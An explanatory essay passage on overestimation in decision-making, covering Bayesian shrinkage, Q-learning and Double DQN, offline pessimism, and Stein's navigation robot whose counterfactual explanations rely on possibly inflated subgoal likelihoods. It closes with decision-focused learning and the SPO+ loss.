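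Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution of how good such options usually are. Suppose savings on routes of this kind average zero with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation. Bayes' rule then halves every estimate, so an apparent saving of 20 metres becomes 10. A more precise estimate shrinks less. If a second route has an estimated saving of 15 metres and its error has a standard deviation of 5, the corrected saving is 12 metres, so the planner should switch to the second route.

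The correction also changes what the number means. The original estimates are right on average for a given true value, but a reader knows the estimate and wants the true value. The corrected figures are right on average for a given set of estimates, which is much closer to the calibration the reader needs. This works only if the prior is sound, and both Ben-Haim and several commenters on the post ask where the prior should come from. An organisation with a long record of similar choices can estimate it from that record. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a correction of this kind reduced bias more than existing methods did in evaluations at Meta Platforms.

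### How the error spreads in Q-learning

Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards, makes such a selection at every update. It stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves that estimate towards

reward received + γ × the highest Q-value in the next state,

where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The highest Q-value is the best-looking of several noisy estimates, so on average it is too high, and the update passes the excess back to the previous state. If ten actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is 0.82 too high on average.

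van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, measured the effect in DQN, a version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network, on Atari video games. They compared the predicted values with the rewards that the trained program went on to collect. The predictions were consistently too high and sometimes vastly so. In two games with extreme overestimates, scores fell when the overestimation set in.

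Optimism can help an agent learn even though overestimation in Q-learning can hurt it, because the overestimates fall in different places. An exploration bonus goes to options that the agent has seldom tried, and it fades as the agent tries them. The errors in Q-learning come from the updates themselves and can affect any action, including ones that the agent has no reason to investigate. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that raising every value equally would do no harm, because the ranking would stay the same. In practice the errors are uneven, so they change the ranking.

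Double Q-learning corrects overestimates caused by luck by keeping two sets of estimates, learned from different experiences. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value. If luck inflated an action's value in the first set, it probably didn't do the same in the second. Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the method for neural networks as Double DQN, which uses an older copy of the same network as the second set to avoid training another one. Double DQN gave more accurate values and much higher scores on several games.

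But an older copy shares many of the original's errors, so some overestimation remains. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two sets of estimates, each on its own samples of past play. Their program outscored Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and overestimated less, but it ran 11% slower.

### Learning from a closed logbook

An agent that can still act will sometimes test its overestimates and correct them, but one that learns from a fixed set of records cannot. Suppose an engineer uses last year's logbook to choose one delivery route, which the robot will then follow for good. One route was on time in 60 of 100 trips. Twenty others have only three recorded trips each, and their true on-time rate is 50%. The chance that at least one of the twenty has a perfect record is 93%, so an engineer who goes by the averages will very likely choose a route that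 looks perfect but is late half the time. An exploration bonus would make this worse, because it favours routes with few recorded trips.

Methods for learning from fixed data therefore often subtract the bonus. With the UCB1 formula, the well-tested route scores 0.6 − 0.32 = 0.28 and a route with three successes in three trips scores 1 − 1.84 = −0.84, so the engineer chooses the well-tested one. Problems with many steps give a further reason for pessimism, because Q-learning would otherwise pick out the actions with the luckiest results in the records and pass their inflated values back through all the earlier states, with no new experience to correct them.

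Pessimism can also rule out good options. If one of the twenty routes were actually on time 90% of the time, the engineer would still reject it, and it would need about 20 successes in 20 trips to overtake the familiar route. Pessimistic scores can also mislead readers as much as optimistic ones. A user who took 0.28 as the chance of an on-time delivery would be 32 points below the route's actual record, about as far off as the user who read lift A's 0.91 as a probability.

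## Why might a planner that weighs probabilities still gain from an inflated one?

The free-space rule lets a planner work without probabilities, and an exploration bonus allows bad trips now for the sake of better ones later. Neither reason for optimism seems to apply to a robot that crosses a building once and already weighs the chance of reaching the goal against the extra travel a dead end would cause. Stein's robot plans this way, yet he suspected that it might need inflated likelihoods to perform well.

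### Subgoals and their expected costs

The robot's planner uses Learning over Subgoals Planning, which Stein, Bradley and Roy (2018) introduced in *Learning over Subgoals for Efficient Navigation of Structured, Unknown Environments*. Its actions are subgoals, which are boundaries between mapped and unmapped space, such as a doorway the robot has not yet looked through. Choosing a subgoal means going to the boundary and exploring beyond it. The planner assumes that the robot will either find a way to the goal or reach a dead end and turn back.

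The expected cost of trying subgoal a first is

Q(a) = D(a) + P_S(a) × R_S(a) + (1 − P_S(a)) × [R_E(a) + min Q(a′)].

- D(a) is the distance to the boundary through mapped space, which the planner calculates from the map.
- P_S(a) is the success likelihood, the chance that exploring beyond the boundary reaches the goal.
- R_S(a) is the cost of success, the expected distance from the boundary to the goal if there is a way through.
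- R_E(a) is the cost of failed exploration, the expected distance the robot travels beyond the boundary before it gives up and comes back.
- min Q(a′) is the expected cost of the best remaining subgoal once the robot has ruled out a.

A neural network estimates P_S, R_S and R_E. The planner calculates the last term with the same equation, so a plan is an order in which to explore the unknown regions. For a robot at the classroom door from the first section, D is 0, R_S is 100 metres, R_E is 40 metres and the last term is the 130-metre hallway, which gives 170 − 70p, as before.

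The robot replans as its map grows and reaches any reachable goal, just like under the free-space rule. Poor estimates from the network only make the trip longer.

Engineers train the network by sending a simulated robot through buildings for which they have complete maps, often with the free-space planner choosing the route. At each step, a program uses the complete map to label every subgoal, setting P_S to 1 if the subgoal leads to the goal and 0 if it doesn't. Because the labels come from the map, the network can also learn from doors that the robot never enters.

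In *Improving Reliable Navigation under Uncertainty via Predictions Informed by Non-Local Information*, Arnob and Stein (2023) train with the same scores as the original planner, including a weighted cross-entropy for P_S. Unweighted cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so the network's best output is the true frequency among doors it can't tell apart. Weights can change the best output. For example, if doors that lead through counted twice as much as dead ends, the best output for a true chance of 0.4 would be 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57. Training could therefore inflate a likelihood even if nobody tried to find the number that gives the best routes.

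### How well the planner has done

In simulations of real floor plans, Stein and colleagues reported an expected distance to the goal 21% shorter than with the free-space rule. Stein's later robot, from 2021, travelled 9.1% less than the free-space planner in university buildings and 23.2% less in mazes. Without one part of its training, described in the next section, it travelled only 5.1% less in the buildings and 1.3% less in the mazes.

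Khanal and Stein (2023) extended the method to teams of robots in *Learning Augmented, Multi-Robot Long-Horizon Navigation in Partially Mapped Environments* and also tested a single robot in mazes. Arnob and Stein compared a local network, which judges each subgoal by what the robot can observe there, with a graph neural network, which combines information from the whole map.

| Average distance travelled | Free-space planner | Subgoals, local network | Subgoals, graph network | Complete map |
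|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, Khanal and Stein (metres) | 207.50 | 162.46 | not tested | 130.55 |
| University buildings, Arnob and Stein (metres) | 44.98 | 47.93 | 40.80 | 31.77 |
| Parallel hallways, Arnob and Stein (grid cells) | 205.93 | 236.47 | 141.37 | 108.37 |

In two of the three tests, the planner with the local network did worse than the free-space planner, which treats every unseen route as open. In the parallel hallways, for example, rooms of one colour connect neighbouring hallways and rooms of the other colour are dead ends, but the colours swap from building to building. A robot can learn which is which by trying a room and remembering the result. The local network cannot use that memory, and its poor predictions made the robot turn back often. In the university buildings, a robot with a complete map would have saved 29% over the free-space planner, and the graph network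 achieved about a third of that saving.

In *Comparison of Model-Free and Model-Based Learning-Informed Planning for PointGoal Navigation* (2022), Li, Debnath and colleagues tested the method on scans of real buildings. With it, a simulated robot reached the goal within 500 steps in 82.0% of trials, compared with 75.9% with the free-space planner. On a score that also rewards short routes, the two were nearly equal, at 60.5 and 60.1. The robot sometimes mapped open floor as blocked. When the researchers gave both planners a perfect map of what the robot had seen, the scores rose to 74.7 and 70.5.

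None of these results shows whether the likelihoods match actual frequencies. For one test, Arnob and Stein chose not to report prediction accuracy because, they said, it does not reflect the gain in performance.

### Why the true probability should win

Suppose that the equation describes the building correctly, the costs are right and the planner finds the cheapest option exactly. Write Q(p, a) for the expected cost of option a when the true chance of success is p. A planner that uses p picks the option a* with the lowest value, so for every other option a′

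Q(p, a*) ≤ Q(p, a′).

A planner that uses a false probability picks either a*, the action with the highest true expected value, or another action. On average, it can match a planner that uses the true probability but cannot beat it.

A particular corridor either leads to the goal or doesn't, so its "true chance" means the fraction that lead there among all corridors that would look the same to the robot, given everything it has seen so far. A robot that overestimates this chance will sometimes get lucky, but not consistently over many such corridors. The graph network can improve on the local one without inflating its estimates, because its better information lets it distinguish rooms that the local one has to treat alike.

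The planner with the local network could also have taken the free-space planner's route through the parallel hallways. With the true probabilities, the right costs and an exact calculation, it would have done at least as well, so it lacked at least one of these. Likewise, if an inflated likelihood shortens the average trip, it must be offsetting a fault somewhere else, and the next step is to look for that fault.

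### One corridor and two vehicles

An inflated probability may help a planner that overestimates how much distance a failed attempt would add. In an invented example, a robot can reach its goal in 20 metres through corridor A if the corridor leads through, which has a true probability of 0.4. Route B always takes 50 metres. The planner assumes that the robot would waste 30 metres on a dead end before taking B, for a total of 80. In fact the robot has a good camera and spots dead ends early, so it would waste only 10 metres, for a total of 60.

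With the honest 0.4, the planner calculates the cost of trying A as

0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 56 metres,

and takes B. But the true average for A is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 60 = 44 metres, so the honest probability has cost the robot 6 metres. Any stated chance above 0.5 would have sent it into A. At 0.6, the two errors cancel exactly, because 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 is also 44. An engineer who compared predicted distances with actual ones would find no error on average, even though both the likelihood and the failure cost were wrong.

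Suppose the robot passes its 0.6 to a second vehicle, a long cart that has to drive to the end of a corridor to turn round. The cart really does travel 80 metres when A fails. Using the 0.6, it calculates an average of 44 metres through A and chooses that route. Its actual average is 56 metres, whereas B would have taken 50.

| Figures used in planning | Robot's choice and true average | Cart's choice and true average |
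|---|---|---|
| Chance 0.4, failure cost 80 m for both | B, 50 m | B, 50 m |
| Chance 0.6, failure cost 80 m for both | A, 44 m | A, 56 m |
| Chance 0.4, each vehicle's own failure cost | A, 44 m | B, 50 m |

Correcting the failure penalty saves the robot the same distance as inflating the probability, and it leaves an accurate probability that the cart can use. The engineer must also remove the inflation. Otherwise, if a corridor's true chance of 0.2 is reported as 0.4, the planner will calculate an average trip of 44 metres when the real average is 52.

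The amount of inflation needed also depends on things that have nothing to do with the corridor. If the planner overstates the total cost of failure by E, the likelihood that makes the expected cost come out right is

P_S + (1 − P_S) × E / (F − S),

where F is the planner's figure for the total cost of failure and S is the cost of success. In the example this is 0.4 + 0.6 × 20/60 = 0.6. If route B were 30 metres long, the answer would be 0.7, and if it were 110 metres long, 0.5. The corridor is the same in all three cases, so no single inflated figure for it will be right wherever it appears.

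This explanation is an inference, since Stein does not mention failure costs when he discusses inflated likelihoods. It is plausible because the labels researchers use for these costs can exceed the distance a robot actually travels. Arnob and Stein use the round trip to the farthest reachable point beyond the boundary, which they call a heuristic. Li and colleagues use the shortest tour that visits every part of the region and returns. If a 10-metre dead-end passage forks into two 15-metre branches, the first label is 50 metres and the second is 80, but a robot that can see to the end of both branches from the fork travels only 20.

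The error can also go the other way. A robot that has to drive down both branches travels 80 metres, so the round-trip label of 50 is too low, and a likelihood below the true one would help. Training adds another error in this direction. Both groups train the cost estimates to minimise the absolute error, which pulls them towards the median, but the equation requires the average. If nine dead ends out of ten add 10 metres and the tenth adds 110, the median is 10 and the average is 20.

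### Buildings with loops

According to Stein, the planner assumes that exploring beyond a subgoal fully reveals one arm of the building, and that the unknown space has no loops. He warned that both performance and explanations may be poor where these assumptions fail. An inflated likelihood might offset these faults, but that is again an inference.

Suppose a robot enters a region through one door, finds no way to the goal and leaves by another door close to its next option. The equation assumes the robot walks back to the first door and then on to that option, so it overestimates how far the robot travels after failing. It also assumes the robot explores the whole region, although the robot recalculates after every step and can leave as soon as something else looks better. An inflated probability would help in both cases.

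But loops can also make the planner overestimate its chance of reaching the goal. Suppose two doors open into the same hall, which has a 50% chance of leading to the goal. If the planner treats the doors as leading to separate regions with a 50% chance each, it calculates a 75% chance that at least one leads to the goal. Raising the likelihoods would increase this overestimate.

### A room worth visiting for its map

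The equation also leaves out anything useful that a robot might learn from a dead end. In *Active Information Gathering for Long-Horizon Navigation Under Uncertainty*, Arnob and Stein (2024) give the example of an office building with a map on display in a room near the start. The room doesn't lead to the goal, but a robot that goes there first can avoid many dead ends later.

Suppose the robot is at the door of such a room, and going in and out takes 20 metres. The rest of the trip averages 180 metres without the map and 120 with it, so the visit reduces the total to 140. Under the original equation, the total with the visit is 20 + 180 = 200 metres, so the robot goes past. Now suppose the planner wrongly gives the room some chance of leading to the goal in 100 metres. Any chance above 20% makes the robot go in, and at 60% the expected total is the correct 140. The robot makes a sensible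 choice, but a user who asks about it is told that a room with only one door has a 60% chance of leading to the goal.

Arnob and Stein use a separate term for this purpose instead of the likelihood. They subtract the value of information from the cost of failure. To label this value for training, a program runs the ordinary planner through a building with a known map. At each step it calculates how much more progress the robot would have made if it had already seen the region in question, then sums the differences. The new planner cut the average cost in ring-shaped offices from 310.57 to 196.65. It averaged 228.11 in a set of parallel hallways, where the earlier version had only matched the free-space planner (253.95 against 252.35). The results show that the missing term mattered in these buildings, which were designed to reward a search for information, but not whether earlier networks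 had inflated P_S to make up for its absence.

### Routes left out and routes passed by

The planner looks ahead through a whole sequence of subgoals, but it cannot consider all of them because seven subgoals can be explored in 5,040 orders and twelve in 479 million. Khanal and Stein limit the planner to seven at a time, as in the original method, while Stein mentions that a single moment in his robot's training data can include images from more than a dozen subgoals. If an omitted subgoal is a good fallback, the planner overestimates how bad a failure would be, and an inflated likelihood may again lead to a better choice. This too is an inference. The direct remedy is to keep good fallbacks among the seven.

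Stein's own reason for inflating the probability is to keep the robot from missing possible routes to the goal. His planner keeps the subgoals it passes over, so the robot can return to them if its first choice fails. But if the first choice reaches the goal by a longer route, the robot never finds the shorter one.

An inflated probability can help when the network's estimates are noisy. Suppose that doors of a certain kind have a 20% chance of leading through. Trying one saves the robot 100 metres if it leads through and wastes 10 if it doesn't, so a door is worth trying when the chance is above about 9%. At 20%, trying it saves 12 metres on average. If the network assigns 5% to half of these doors and 35% to the other half at random, its estimates are right on average, but the robot skips half the doors and misses an average saving of 12 metres at each. Adding 10 percentage points to every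 estimate would make it try them all.

The calibrated estimate for all of these doors is 20%, which would send the robot through them just as reliably without affecting its choices at other doors. If a different kind of door has a true chance of 5% and the network estimates it correctly, the extra 10 points would send the robot through those doors too, at an average loss of 4.5 metres each.

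## What did a robot built to explain itself tell its users?

In the robot Stein built in 2021, the planner uses subgoal likelihoods to choose a route, and a second program puts the same likelihoods into sentences for anyone who asks why the robot went that way.

Stein picked the subgoal planner because it met his three conditions for a planner that people can understand. It chooses between actions that a person would recognise, such as following a hallway, and leaves small turns of 5° or 10° to another program. It works out explicitly what may follow from each action. It sums up each action in a few quantities with an ordinary meaning. These conditions do not require the quantities to be accurate, so a planner that rates every door 30 points too high meets them as well as a calibrated one.

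### From a question to a sentence

Suppose the robot has chosen option a, and a person asks why it did not choose option h. It could answer that a had the lower expected cost, which would be true but no help. Stein's robot instead reports how its estimates would have had to differ for it to choose h. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. The program begins with the difference in expected cost,

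ΔQ = Q(h) − Q(a),

which is positive because the robot prefers a. It then goes through these steps:

1. Calculate how a small change in each weight of the neural network would alter ΔQ.
2. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers ΔQ fastest. This is gradient descent, the usual way to train a network.
3. Recalculate the likelihoods and costs for every subgoal, and from them ΔQ.
4. Repeat until ΔQ is no longer positive, which means that the robot would now choose h.
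5. Fit the most important changes into ready-made sentences.

With the invented distances from the classroom example, ΔQ is 130 − (170 − 70p) = 70p − 40, or 23 metres at p = 0.9. Gradient descent lowers p to about 0.57. The robot then reports that it would have taken the hallway if it had given the classroom a 57% chance instead of 90%.

The program can change the likelihood only by changing the network's weights. A logistic function keeps the likelihood, p, between 0 and 1. A small change in the function's input changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, a factor of 0.09 at p = 0.9 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999. Gradient descent can therefore stall when the network is nearly certain. Stein gives these vanishing gradients as one reason the program sometimes finds no explanation. The program also has to reject some results because they contain impossible values, such as a negative expected cost.

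A robot with a dozen subgoals has 36 estimates, too many for one answer, so the program reports four. It ranks the estimates by how much each contributes to the change in ΔQ in one step of gradient descent, then updates the weights using only the top four. The other estimates still shift a little because they all depend on the same weights, and the test in step 4 uses all 36. If someone changed only the four reported estimates, the robot might not change its choice. Stein argues that the explanation is still accurate because updating the network until those four reach their reported values does change the choice.

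His main example comes from a simulated maze in which green markings on the floor show the only route to the goal. The robot chose Subgoal 0 although the green path led to Subgoal 1. When asked why it had not gone to Subgoal 1 first, it listed four changes.

| Estimate | Value the robot used | Value at which it would have switched |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Subgoal 0 leads to the goal | 98% | 36% |
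| Distance to the goal through Subgoal 0 | 5.7 m | 6.0 m |
| Chance that Subgoal 1 leads to the goal | 86% | 94% |
| Distance to the goal through Subgoal 1 | 6.0 m | 5.8 m |

Both the 98% and the 36% are wrong, since the only route lies elsewhere. Gradient descent stopped at 36% because the robot's preference had changed, and it would have stopped at a different figure if the distances had been different. A user could easily read "36%, down from 98%" as a correction, and would still greatly overrate a dead end.

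To alter the choice, gradient descent changes the model by following the steepest slope from the current weights. This usually keeps the change small but does not guarantee the smallest one. Stein slightly overstates this in a blog post about the work, saying that gradient descent finds the smallest change that would do it.

### Learning from an all-seeing oracle

The training works much like the explanations. For each environment, Stein sent a free-space planner on 1,000 simulated trips and recorded what the robot could see at every step. A program with the complete map, called the oracle, then picked the subgoal on the shortest route. For each record, the training program compares the oracle's choice with the alternative that currently looks best, and changes the weights slightly to make the oracle's choice look better. This is one step towards explaining why the robot did not follow the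 oracle. If the robot already agrees with the oracle, the program widens the gap between their choice and the next best.

With ΔQ now standing for the cost of the oracle's choice minus the cost of the alternative, the training program minimises

L_comp = √(1 + ln(1 + e^ΔQ)).

The slope of this function determines how strongly a record affects the weights. If costs are in metres, the slope is about 0.25 when the oracle's choice looks 2 metres longer, 0.05 when it looks 100 metres longer and almost zero when it looks 10 metres shorter. Training therefore concentrates on close decisions, where a small change in the estimates can change the route. Stein found this especially important in complex buildings, where a robot that sees only part of the map cannot always match the oracle.

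L_comp contains the oracle's choice and the estimated costs, but not how often a kind of door leads through. The table shows how this can affect the estimated likelihood that a classroom leads through. It assumes that the classrooms all look alike to the robot and uses the distances from the first section. The oracle enters the classrooms that lead through and takes the hallway past the rest. The likelihood given is the one that minimises the average of L_comp, with every other estimate held fixed.

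| Classrooms that lead through | Likelihood that minimises L_comp |
|---|---|
| 5% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 95% | 62% |

All five likelihoods lie near 57%, the point at which the robot switches. They are in the right order, but nobody could use them as probabilities, because a classroom that almost never leads through gets 52% and one that almost always does gets 62%.

Copying the oracle can also lead to the wrong route, because the oracle never has to take a risk. If 54% of the classrooms lead through, the oracle enters more than half of them, so the best likelihood under L_comp is just above 57% and the robot goes in. Its average trip is then 132 metres, compared with 130 by the hallway. The opposite error can happen with the doors from the last section, which lead through 20% of the time and are worth trying at any chance above about 9%. The oracle skips four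 out of five of these doors, so the best likelihood under L_comp is about 7% and the robot skips them all.

Stein combined L_comp with two other terms. One is a supervised cross-entropy term that pulls the likelihoods towards how often subgoals really lead to the goal. He included it because the flat ends of the logistic function can stall training. The other penalises negative costs and keeps the expected cost within rough bounds. The final likelihoods are a compromise between the three terms, and their accuracy depends partly on how the terms are weighted.

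If the images show clearly which subgoals lead to the goal, the terms hardly conflict. A network that recognises the green path can give likelihoods near 0 and 1 that match both the labels and the oracle's choices. The terms conflict when identical-looking doors lead to different things, as they often do in real buildings.

The supervised term does not guarantee calibration even without L_comp. The training program saves a record at every step, so a doorway that stays in view for 200 steps can count 200 times. If dead ends stay in view longer than doors that lead through, the network will learn a frequency lower than the actual fraction of doors that lead through.

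In the maze, a strong supervised term was enough by itself for good navigation. To show what his new training added, Stein cut that term's weight by a factor of 40 for every learned planner tested there, including the baseline he trained without L_comp. The term still favours the same likelihoods at the lower weight, but they have less influence on the network.

The 98% estimate came from this baseline, whose network had learned poorly from a weak signal. Its training never rewarded it for matching the oracle's choices, so the mistake is not an example of a likelihood inflated to produce better routes.

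### Shorter trips as evidence of good explanations

Stein tested each planner on 1,000 trips through new mazes and 1,000 through new university buildings. He had modelled the buildings on more than a hundred real floor plans and filled them with clutter.

| Planner | Average distance, mazes | Average distance, university buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Free-space planner | 19.45 | 46.70 |
| Learned baseline, without L_comp | 19.17 | 44.34 |
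| Trained with L_comp, all estimates | 14.94 | 43.52 |
| Trained with L_comp, four estimates at a time | 14.94 | 42.46 |

The large gap in the maze partly reflects the weakened supervised term, since Stein says a strong one would have been enough there. In the university buildings, training with L_comp on four estimates at a time shortened the average trip by 4.2% compared with the learned baseline. Each planner came from a single training run with the same random seed, and Stein gave no error bars. With a thousand test trips, we can measure one trained network quite well, but we can't tell how much a second training run would have changed the result. That uncertainty matters most for the 2.4% difference between training on four estimates and training on all of them, which Stein left for further study.

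He treats these distances as a measure of how good the explanations are. He argues that if training consists of many small steps towards explanations, and the robot learns to navigate well from them, the explanations must contain useful information. That is reasonable evidence about the updates to the network. But a person gets only a sentence with four changes in it, and may not be able to use it as effectively as gradient descent uses adjustments to thousands of weights.

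The test also cannot detect the problem Stein warns about. If an inflated likelihood shortens the robot's trips, the shorter distance counts as evidence of better explanations, so a robot that "cheats" would score higher than one with accurate estimates. The paper's main text does not compare the likelihoods with how often subgoals led to the goal, although the simulator supplied that information as training labels.

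### Fifty corrected failures

Stein also tested whether a single explanation could correct a robot during a trip, which he called an intervention. The program generates an explanation as usual, but the robot keeps the changed weights and plans with them until it reaches the goal.

He chose the 50 trips through university buildings on which his best learned planner had done worst compared with the free-space planner. On each trip, he intervened at the start of the longest stretch in which the robot disagreed with the oracle. On one trip, the robot had turned away from a hallway to search classrooms and offices. After the intervention, it continued down the hallway and reached the goal without another correction.

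| The 50 selected trips | Average distance | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, no intervention | 124.24 | – |
| Intervention using four estimates | 93.77 | 37 of 50 |
| Intervention using all estimates | 92.81 | 43 of 50 |
| Free-space planner | 85.05 | – |

The interventions cut the average distance by about a quarter, but the corrected robot still travelled 9 to 10% farther than the free-space planner, which needs no training. Because Stein picked the worst trips, the reduction is also a poor guide to what an explanation would do on an ordinary trip. Over all 1,000 trips, he puts the reduction at 3.6 or 3.7%.

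Stein's abstract gives a total improvement of 12.7% over the free-space planner after interventions, but the published averages imply about 12.3%. The 12.7% figure probably comes from adding 9.1% and 3.6%, although the first is a percentage of the free-space planner's distance and the second is a percentage of the learned planner's.

If the 50 trips were part of the 1,000 in the main test, the learned planner averaged 38.2 on the other 950 and the free-space planner 44.7. These figures suggest that the learned planner usually saved distance but occasionally added a lot, although removing a planner's worst trips is bound to improve its average. A user would want to know which kind of trip was under way. In this experiment, the trips and moments were chosen using the free-space planner's results and the oracle's complete map, and a person in an unfamiliar building has neither.

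No person took part in the interventions either. Stein notes that in practice someone would read the explanation before deciding whether to accept the change, but his experiment measured how well the robot drove after the change.

An intervention stops as soon as the robot prefers the oracle's choice, so it does not make the likelihoods accurate. The robot keeps the new weights for the rest of the trip, so a user who asks about a different door half an hour later gets a likelihood from a network altered to change one earlier decision.

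### Faithful to the decision, false about the building

Stein writes in his blog post that the explanations are "guaranteed to be accurate". In the paper, an accurate explanation is one that faithfully describes how the robot reached its decision, so an accurate explanation can still be wrong about the building.

The 90% figure for the classroom can mean that the network produced 0.9 and that the planner used this number when it chose the door. An engineer can check this in the robot's log. It is sure to be true, because the program calculates the explanation from the same network and equation that chose the route. The figure can also mean that about 90% of classrooms like this one lead through, but nothing in the calculation tests that.

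A faithful account of a false estimate can be very useful to an engineer. In the maze, the 98% showed where the network had gone wrong, and anyone who could see the green path could tell that the figure was false. A building manager deciding whether to send a trolley through the classroom has no such path to check, and the robot's figure may be the only information the manager has about what lies behind the door.

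Inflation can also make a close decision look like an easy one. Suppose the classroom's true chance is 60% and the robot switches at 57%. The two options are almost equal, but a robot with an inflated estimate reports that it would have switched only if the chance had been 57% instead of 90%. Stein suggests in the post that an explanation of a good choice can reassure a user that the robot's predictions are "already pretty good". A wide gap between the estimate and the switching point shows that a small change in the estimate would not alter the route, but not that the estimate is right, and an inflated estimate makes the gap wider.

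The main text of the paper does not report how often the inflation Stein suspected happens, or how large it is. The calculation for L_comp shows that his training could make likelihoods too high or too low, but the supervised term may have kept them close to the true frequencies.

Stein also considers leaving out exact numbers and telling users only that one route would have to be less likely or another more likely. He thinks this might make the explanations easier to read, and says that finding the best form will take studies with people. Vaguer wording would remove the false precision of a figure like 98%, but it would still mislead the manager if the robot called a dead end "very likely" to lead to the goal.

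Other researchers have built explanations that do not depend on the planner's own likelihoods. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) describes a simulated robot that learns to move between rooms and answers questions such as why it went right. Its answers use a probability of success, which the program estimates from memory, by a separate learning process or by "introspection". The robot also has Q-values, which normally determine what a learning agent does. A probability kept separate from the Q-values can be accurate even when they are biased. But the robot may not have based its choice on that probability, so an explanation could give the correct chance of success without giving the real reason for the choice.

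*Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025) instead explains a robot's actions by identifying changes to its surroundings that would alter them. In one test, a small wheeled robot had a clear path to a goal straight ahead, and the program searched for obstacles that would make it reverse. The researchers placed a cardboard box like one of the suggested obstacles in front of the robot, and it began by reversing, as predicted. In a different situation, the program suggested that more obstacles in front would make the robot drive forward, which seemed illogical to the researchers. Users can check whether such an explanation is faithful by placing boxes around the robot, whereas checking an explanation that refers to the robot's estimates requires access to the network. Even if successful, either check shows only how the robot behaves.

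### Later work

Stein's explanations stop at the likelihoods, and he acknowledges that how these estimates are derived from camera images remains opaque. *Interpreting neural network predictions of unseen space* (2023), a short project description from George Mason University, outlines a plan to study that step by finding which parts of a maze image drive a network's predictions and comparing two networks trained in different environments. It gives no results. Such a tool might reveal that a network's prediction depended on the wall instead of the green path, but it would not show whether outcomes given a 90% likelihood occurred 90% of the time.

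Stein's group has also kept working on correcting robots after training. The poster *Fast and Reliable Online Retraining and Adaptation for Robot Planning* cites the 2021 paper alongside the policy-selection method that replays finished trips. George Mason University's *All Publications* lists a 2024 paper on adapting to new places during use and a 2025 paper on household robots that prepare for later tasks. A 2026 journal paper, listed on the group's home page, extends that preparation to rearranging objects. These papers are about how robots adapt and plan, not Stein's open question of how well people can use the explanations.

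Paudel and Stein, from the same group, trained their likelihoods by supervised learning, as in the original subgoal planner, rather than to match an oracle's choices. Their network therefore does not have the conflict between L_comp and the labels.

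## What happens to estimates that are trained for good decisions?

Stein trained his robot partly by adjusting it to prefer the oracle's choices, whether or not that made its likelihoods accurate. Researchers who plan deliveries, stock levels and investments have developed the same idea more generally as decision-focused learning, and have worked out much of the theory of how it affects estimates.

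The usual method has two steps. For example, a delivery company first trains a model to predict the travel time on each road from the weather, the hour and the traffic, then gives the predictions to a program that finds the fastest route. Training reduces the prediction error, such as the average squared difference between predicted and actual times. A five-minute error counts the same on a road no van would take as on one of two nearly equal routes, where it could make the program choose the slower one. Decision-focused learning keeps both steps but trains the model to reduce the actual travel time of the routes the program chooses.

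### The cost of a wrong choice

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, measure this cost with what they call the SPO loss, after the initials of their title. It is the decision loss from the first section:

decision loss = true cost of the decision taken on the prediction − true cost of the best decision.

Say route A takes 30 minutes and route B takes 40. If a model predicts 36 and 35, the driver takes B, and the decision loss is 10 minutes. Predictions of 25 and 60 are less accurate overall, but the driver takes A, and the decision loss is zero. A model that predicted zero minutes for every route would make them all tie, and a lucky tie-break would give it a decision loss of zero too. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore assume that the driver takes the worst of the tied routes.

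Liu's (2026) tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* extends the earlier argument for true probabilities to costs, where no prediction has a lower average decision loss than the true averages. This holds when the cost of a decision is a sum of the predicted quantities, as the time for a route is a sum over its roads. Accurate predictions also guarantee good decisions. With two routes, for example, the decision loss can never exceed the sum of the two prediction errors. But many inaccurate predictions also have zero decision loss, so minimising that loss need not produce accurate predictions.

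Decision loss is hard to train on directly. If the model raises its prediction for B from 35 to 35.9 minutes, the loss stays at 10, and just above 36 it drops to zero. The slope is zero everywhere except at the tie at 36, where the loss jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to use for adjusting the prediction.

Elmachtoub and Grigas get round this with a substitute, the SPO+ loss. Write C(r) for the true cost of route r, Ĉ(r) for its predicted cost and r* for the route that is truly best. Then

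SPO+ loss = max over r of [C(r) − 2Ĉ(r)] + 2Ĉ(r*) − C(r*).

The maximum is at least as large as the value of the bracket for the route the driver takes. If that value replaces the maximum, the formula gives the decision loss plus twice the amount by which r* looks more expensive than the chosen route. That amount cannot be negative, because the driver takes the route that looks cheapest. The SPO+ loss is therefore never lower than the decision loss, so a model that reduces the SPO+ loss to zero makes no wrong choices. The SPO+ loss is also convex for linear models, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a low point that is not the lowest.

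For routes of 30 and 40 minutes, the formula reduces to 10 − 2 × (predicted B − predicted A), or zero if that is negative. Each extra minute in the predicted gap lowers the loss by 2, until the loss reaches zero at a gap of 5 minutes, half the true gap.

| Predicted minutes for A and B | Decision loss | SPO+ loss | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 40 (the truth) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 36 and 35 | 10 | 12 | 30.5 |
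| 3 and 4 | 0 | 8 | 1,012.5 |
| 130 and 140 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 300 and 400 | 0 | 0 | 101,250 |

Real travel times vary from day to day, so the model must make one prediction for many days that look alike. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that if the true costs vary symmetrically around their average, and some milder conditions hold, the average SPO+ loss is lowest when the model predicts the true averages. With two routes, this can apply only to the difference between the predicted times, because adding the same number of minutes to both leaves the loss unchanged. Decision-focused training therefore need not distort the comparison between routes if the model is flexible enough and has plenty of data.

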